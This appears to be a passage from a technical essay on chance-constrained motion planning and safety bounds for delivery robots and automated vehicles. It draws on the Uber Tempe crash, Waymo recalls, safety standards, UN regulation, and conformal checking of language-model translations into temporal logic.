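A planner has recursive feasibility if a solution at the first step ensures a solution at every later step. The delivery robot's planner does not have this property. After a second measurement, the robot must stop at least 0.33 m short of the new estimate to keep the risk to no more than 1%. If that estimate is below 4.73 m, the robot would have to stop before reaching the bay, so no plan exists. This happens in 2.8% of runs.

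Engineers can prove recursive feasibility under bounded disturbances by reusing the old plan. Each plan must end in a state where a known input can keep the robot safe, such as standing still in a clear area. At the next step, the rest of the old plan plus that input is a valid new plan. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses this argument with a probabilistic tube. Requiring such a final state would also have protected the cart that saw the wall too late.

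Gaussian disturbances have no bound, so the robot can reach a state from which the old plan no longer satisfies the constraints. Some controllers avoid this problem by planning from the predicted state instead of the measured one. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) and *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) both prove recursive feasibility this way. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that a low probability of a puncture at departure doesn't help a driver who now has a flat tyre. They are right that the driver needs a guarantee that applies from the current state, but the original probability remains correct as an average over all trips.

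Fiacchini and colleagues plan from the measured state and, if no plan exists, enlarge the permitted region by the smallest factor that makes one possible. They prove that the expected need for enlargement disappears over time. That result fits a system whose controller steers it back to the middle of its permitted region, but not a robot whose task takes it up to a wall. For that robot, enlarging the region could also allow a plan that hits the wall.

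The delivery robot example illustrates the drawbacks of the possible responses. Suppose that after the second measurement the robot drives as far into the bay as a 1% risk allows, and that it needs another response only when no plan meets that limit. The second and third columns apply to a new estimate of 4.7 m, and the last two columns apply to all runs.

| Response | Stopping point | Risk of contact | Contact, all runs | Contact or no delivery, all runs |
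|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop well short of the bay | 4.0 m | under 0.0001% | 0.97% | 3.7% |
| Relax the task and unload in front of the bay | 4.37 m | 1% | 1.00% | 3.7% |
| Deliver at the lowest possible risk | 4.40 m | 1.7% | 1.07% | 1.07% |
| Return to the first plan | 4.535 m | 12% | 1.45% | 1.45% |

Stopping preserves the guarantee about contact but violates the mission-level guarantee, which includes the delivery. Minimising risk comes close to meeting both, but in some runs the robot follows a plan whose estimated risk exceeds 1%. Enlarging the permitted region as little as possible would produce the same behaviour here.

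Returning to the first plan after bad news raises the total risk above 1%, even though following that plan in every run would keep it at 1%. The robot accepts the first plan's high risk in runs with bad news, and in runs with good news it takes extra risk by driving further into the bay. Wang and Gros's condition prevents this mixture by comparing each new plan with the old one after good news as well as bad.

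Some machines cannot safely stop where they are. A drone has to land and a car may have to leave the junction first, so engineers verify such a manoeuvre in advance and require every plan to keep it feasible. The manoeuvre can also fail, so it needs its own share of δ. If the robot uses it in 2.8% of runs and it fails in 1% of those, it adds about 0.03 percentage points to the mission's risk.

A designer who prefers to relax the task should put the order of concessions in the specification before the mission starts, so that the robot gives up a deadline before a delivery and a delivery before its distance from people. For the delivery robot, the deadline is the smallest concession. If the robot has time for a third independent measurement after an estimate of 4.7 m, it has a 65% chance of finding a plan that reaches the bay within the original 1% risk limit.

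## What does a proved bound say about the safety of a deployed vehicle or robot?

A planner limits the probability of failure per mission, whereas accident statistics count deaths per mile. Dividing the risk level by the length of the mission makes the two comparable. A failure probability of 0.001 per 10-mile trip is 0.0001 per mile, or an average of one failure every 10,000 miles, which many drivers cover in a year.

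*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026 by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of the year. That is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death per ten million 10-mile trips. This baseline is uncertain, since the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12. Both rates include crashes involving drunk drivers, motorcycles and icy roads, so a robotaxi that operates only in a city with a dry climate needs a stricter comparison.

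| Risk per 10-mile trip | Average distance between failures | Gaussian margin, in standard deviations | Failure-free miles needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 miles | 2.33 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 miles | 3.09 | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 10 million miles | 4.75 | 30 million |
| 0.00001% (US death rate) | 98 million miles | 5.20 | 294 million |

The third column shows that the margin grows slowly as the allowed risk falls. If the standard deviation is 0.2 m, reducing the risk from 0.1% to the US death rate adds only 42 cm. But the calculation then depends on errors more than five standard deviations from the mean, which a Gaussian sensor would produce about once in ten million measurements. If the errors instead follow the heavy-tailed t-distribution from the section on error models, with the same standard deviation, the 5.2-sigma margin fails in 0.14% of trips, about 14,000 times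 the planned rate.

The margin of 5.2 standard deviations is also calculated as if the trip had only one opportunity to fail. At 30 mph the trip lasts 20 minutes, so a planner that checks its constraints ten times a second checks them 12,000 times. If it divides the allowed risk equally among those checks, it needs a margin of 6.7 standard deviations at each one.

Most violations of a specification are not fatal, so the conversion must also include the probability that a violation is fatal. Suppose the formula forbids all contact and one contact in a thousand is fatal. The planner may then allow a contact probability of about 0.0001 per trip, which engineers can check in roughly 300,000 miles. But the one-in-a-thousand figure has to come from crash data, and it varies with speed and with whom the vehicle hits.

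### How many test miles a bound needs

The table's last column uses the rule of three at 95% confidence. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for automated cars in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 13 years to cover 294 million miles.

Passing such a test also depends largely on luck. A vehicle exactly as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. To give the safer vehicle an 80% chance of passing, the test would have to allow up to 12 deaths and run for about 1.9 billion miles. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, or engineers would have to show that each update left the risk unchanged.

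Road testing therefore cannot confirm a bound at this level before a vehicle goes on sale. Engineers have to rely on the proof and on evidence for its assumptions, and accidents show which assumptions tend to fail.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber had fitted with a developmental driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the main technical finding, which is that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never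 classified her correctly or predicted her path. The system kept changing its classification, and according to DeepLearning.AI's *Blind Spot*, each change reset the tracking.

A chance-constrained planner would have had to keep the car clear of Herzberg's predicted positions with probability 1 − δ. A safe plan existed, because at 40 mph a car covers 100 m in 5.6 seconds and can brake to a stop in about 25 m. But the belief was wrong, because a tracker that has just restarted has no data on how fast an object is moving. Suppose it treats the object as stationary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 7.8 m in 5.6 seconds, and the planner would give that movement a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The constraint would have held with an enormous margin until shortly before the crash. A belief that spread its probability over several classes and kept her movement history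 would have shown the danger.

The proof also assumes that the vehicle can carry out the plan. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. The human operator was the remaining safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The risk bound must include the chance that a fallback of this kind fails, and with a distracted operator that chance would have exceeded any plausible allowance.

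Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan at the time, according to Fortune (2019).

### Floods and construction zones, 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into the flooded section.

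The perception system had detected a possible hazard, so the fault lay in how the car responded to an uncertain detection. A rule written with C2TL's probabilistic negation could produce this kind of response, because it stops the car only if the lane is almost certainly impassable. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank, so this is only one possible explanation. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. These measures reduce how often a car has to make this decision, but they don't correct how it decides.

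The failures behind Waymo's construction-zone recall of July 2026 came in groups. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed these seven events to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

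A planner can keep a car out of a closed lane only if the closure appears in its belief. A missed closure, like a missed box in front of a wall, produces no constraint. The dates are also evidence against treating each trip as an independent draw. If a fleet passed 1,000 closures a day, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failure, seven or more failures would occur on the same day about once in 33 years. Cars that run the same software and meet the same unusual arrangement of cones fail together, so a million miles on similar roads can provide far less evidence than a million independent miles would.

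### What safety cases and regulations ask for

Two voluntary standards address such failures. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, for example when a camera cannot recognise an unusual object. Developers who follow it sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, reduce the known hazards, and search for unknown ones. Developers who follow UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, write a safety case, which is a structured argument that connects claims about safety to evidence. An independent assessor examines the safety case. UL 4600 does not set a failure rate that every vehicle must achieve.

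The new United Nations rules take the same approach. Governments established a global technical regulation on automated driving in June 2026 and adopted a parallel UN Regulation in committee, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Neither binds manufacturers directly yet. Each country must first write the global regulation into its own law. The UN Regulation, number 185, cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July 2026.

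According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft requires manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, define the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, test it on tracks, on roads and in credible simulations, and monitor it after release. The safety case must show that the vehicle is free from "unreasonable risk". The vehicle's driving behaviour also "shall not cause a collision", which, read literally, sets δ to zero. The draft contains no quantitative performance threshold, so the manufacturer has to argue what level of remaining risk is reasonable.

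Jurisdictions differ in how much they require before a vehicle is sold. The European Union requires approval in advance. Its regulation on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to occupants or other road users in the relevant scenarios. The version adopted in 2022 also gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which at 30 mph is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, a third of the US rate. The United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving in March 2026, according to Sidley, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. China's representative told the UN working party that the country is preparing a national rule that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

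### A conditional bound as evidence

A safety case can use a proved bound if it states the conditions. Let A be the event that all of the proof's assumptions hold on a trip. Then

Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(failure and A) + Pr(not A)

The planner bounds the first term by δ. If δ is 10⁻⁷ but some assumption fails on one trip in 10,000, the total is 0.0001001. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁹ would barely change the total. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the belief is calibrated, that the detector reports the relevant objects, that the vehicle follows its plan and that the formula describes the task.

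Some assumptions, such as the shape of a sensor's error distribution, hold on every trip or on none. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the errors are Gaussian, and the alternative is the heavy-tailed distribution above. Their expected failure probability per trip is then at least 0.01 × 0.0014, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 140 times the target. To bring the heavy-tailed case's contribution down to the target, they would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the errors are Gaussian. Almost all the work in a car's safety case is therefore outside the proof.

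The delivery robot is an easier case because it moves slowly, a brush against the wall does little harm, and 300 representative deliveries are enough to check a 1% bound directly.

### When the formula is wrong

Even a perfect planner with a perfect belief satisfies only the formula it receives. If a specification prohibits collisions and leaving the road but does not mention water, a plan through a flood can satisfy it with probability 1.

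Rules can also contradict each other, as the Singapore rules on parked cars and double white lines do. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 is a documented case. Its cars had to stay stopped while a school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. They also had to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. In simplified form, the two rules are

G(bus_signal ⇒ stopped)

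G(impeding ⇒ moving)

If a car is impeding the bus while the signal is on, no behaviour satisfies both rules. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the second rule had long been present without causing this behaviour. A software release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars began to classify themselves as blocking the bus, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its correction prioritises staying stopped.

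Which of two conflicting rules applied thus depended on the accuracy of a prediction, and test miles driven before August could not have revealed the problem. Some logics let the designer state priorities explicitly. Tumova and colleagues mention weighted STL, in which some parts of a formula matter more than others.

Few users can write such formulas. Tumova and colleagues list structured English, graphical interfaces, learning from demonstrations and, more recently, translation by language models as alternatives. A translation can be wrong but still be a valid formula, so a syntax checker will not detect the error. For example, "Wait at the door until the nurse arrives, then enter within a minute" is mistranslated if the minute starts when the robot reaches the door instead of when the nurse arrives.

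Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, published in August, add a decision to accept or withhold each translation. Their method works with any translator:

1. A filter compares the instruction with earlier ones and rejects it if it is too unusual.
2. The translator writes a formula. A language model turns it back into English, and another model judges how well the result matches the instruction.
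3. The translator repeats the task five times, and the software measures how many of the formulas are logically equivalent.
4. The two measures together give a suspicion score. The system accepts the formula if the score is below a threshold.

The threshold comes from n instructions with known correct formulas. It is the highest one for which

(number of wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

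where α is the permitted probability that the system accepts a wrong formula. With n = 200 and α = 0.10, at most 19 wrong formulas may pass. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

Without this selection, GPT-5.2, now an older model, got about 48% of formulas wrong on the STL and LTL tests after seeing twenty examples. A smaller model trained for the task got about 15% wrong in SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations between objects. These rates are somewhat too high because the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

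| Permitted rate of accepted errors: 10% | Share of instructions accepted |
|---|---|
| STL, GPT-5.2 | 34.7% |
| SpaTiaL, trained model | 88.9% |
| LTL, GPT-5.2 | 0% |

Wang and colleagues tested three levels of difficulty and six values of α on STL. In all 18 cases, the average rate of accepted errors stayed below α or within one standard error of it, although in one case the system accepted nothing. When they calibrated the same score by the usual conformal rule, which controls a different quantity, the rate exceeded α in 13 cases.

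The 10% limit is on accepted errors as a share of all instructions, including those the system withholds. If the STL system reaches that limit, 0.10/0.347, or 29%, of the formulas passed to the planner are wrong. A user who reads "10% risk" as the chance that an accepted formula is wrong would underestimate that chance by almost a factor of three.

Wang and colleagues also calibrated the STL system at one level of difficulty and tested it at another. Without the filter, the rate exceeded 10% in four of six combinations and reached 15.1%. They write that all six unfiltered rates were 10.9% or higher, but their table lists 6.4% and 8.3% for two of them. With the filter, only one combination stayed above 10%, still at 15.1%, because the filter did not flag those instructions as unusual. Even when the difficulty did not change, two of the three levels exceeded the 10% limit with the filter on,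 at 11.0% and 13.7%. This can happen because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

These numbers are on a different scale from the planner's. A mission with δ = 0.001 and a 10% chance of starting from a wrong formula has a combined bound of 10.1%. The method would need about ten million instructions with known formulas to certify a translation error rate of one in ten million. For a fixed set of safety rules, experts can write and review the formulas once, and users can then add only goals. For everyday requests, a robot can show the user what the formula would make it do and ask for confirmation.

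### Exposed assumptions or false precision

Supporters of explicit bounds can accept all of this. Every vehicle that moves takes some risk, and an engineer who sets a safety distance by feel has also chosen a δ without writing it down. When the bound is stated, others can ask why the standard deviation is 0.2 m, or how many more deliveries would be cancelled if the risk had to be ten times lower. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how developers can formalise a design early to find problems such as conflicting requirements, a use of formal methods that does not depend on any guarantee for the finished system. For example, a solver can find the contradiction between the two school-bus rules without any driving.

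Critics can reply that when an engineer proves a bound of 10⁻⁷ on the assumption that the errors are Gaussian and the detector misses nothing, a manager or regulator remembers only the 10⁻⁷. An engineer can also lower the bound at any time, since δ is an input to the planner, and for a Gaussian belief this takes only a few more centimetres of margin. None of the failures in Tempe, Phoenix or San Francisco would have shown up as a larger δ. A team that concentrates on the calculated part of the risk may also neglect the rest, which caused all of these failures.

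The objection succeeds if nobody can test the assumptions at the level of the stated risk. At 1%, people can test them, and the bound is then close to an ordinary engineering claim. At 10⁻⁷, the bound is useful for comparing two plans under the same model, but there is almost no evidence for it as a predicted accident rate. Publishing δ together with the estimated probability that each assumption fails would answer much of the criticism, but it would not cover hazards that nobody has thought of. The main evidence about those hazards comes from monitoring vehicles in service, which the UN rules require.

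### Who may set the risk level

Most of the planning literature leaves the choice of δ to the user. This is reasonable if only the user bears the loss from a failure, as when a robot hits its owner's wall. But a passenger who chooses a higher δ to arrive sooner imposes part of the risk on pedestrians, who gain nothing from the shorter trip and have not agreed to the risk.

Manufacturers currently make many of these judgements first. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. An earlier recall, in May 2025, followed 16 reported collisions with gates, chains and similar objects, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo discussed with the agency how to evaluate the comparative risk of automated vehicles while it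 was correcting that software. Waymo has the best data for such comparisons but also a financial interest in the result.

Human drivers are an attractive benchmark because the public already lives with the risk they pose. But a vehicle could match their average death rate while protecting its passengers better than human drivers do and endangering pedestrians more. The benchmark also doesn't specify how total deaths should change as fleets grow. If 3,871 cars, the number in the construction-zone recall, each make twenty 10-mile trips a day, matching the US death rate means about three deaths a year. Ten times as many cars would mean about thirty, though these would not be additional deaths if the cars replaced human driving that would have killed as many people.

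Other fields cap the risk to each individual. In guidance from 2001, the UK's Health and Safety Executive sets the limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If delivery robots pass a resident 20 times a day, each pass may carry a risk of death of at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep that resident's risk at 1 in a million per year. A limit per mission does not cap any one person's yearly risk, because it is the same whether a robot passes a thousand people once each or one person a thousand times.

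Whoever sets an individual limit must answer to bystanders as well as to the company, which in practice means a legislature or a regulator. The manufacturer would then divide the permitted risk among missions and show its evidence. Users could still choose a lower δ, or a higher one for failures that affect only themselves, such as a late parcel. A specification can separate these failures from those that affect others by giving contact with people its own chance constraint, which no user setting can relax.
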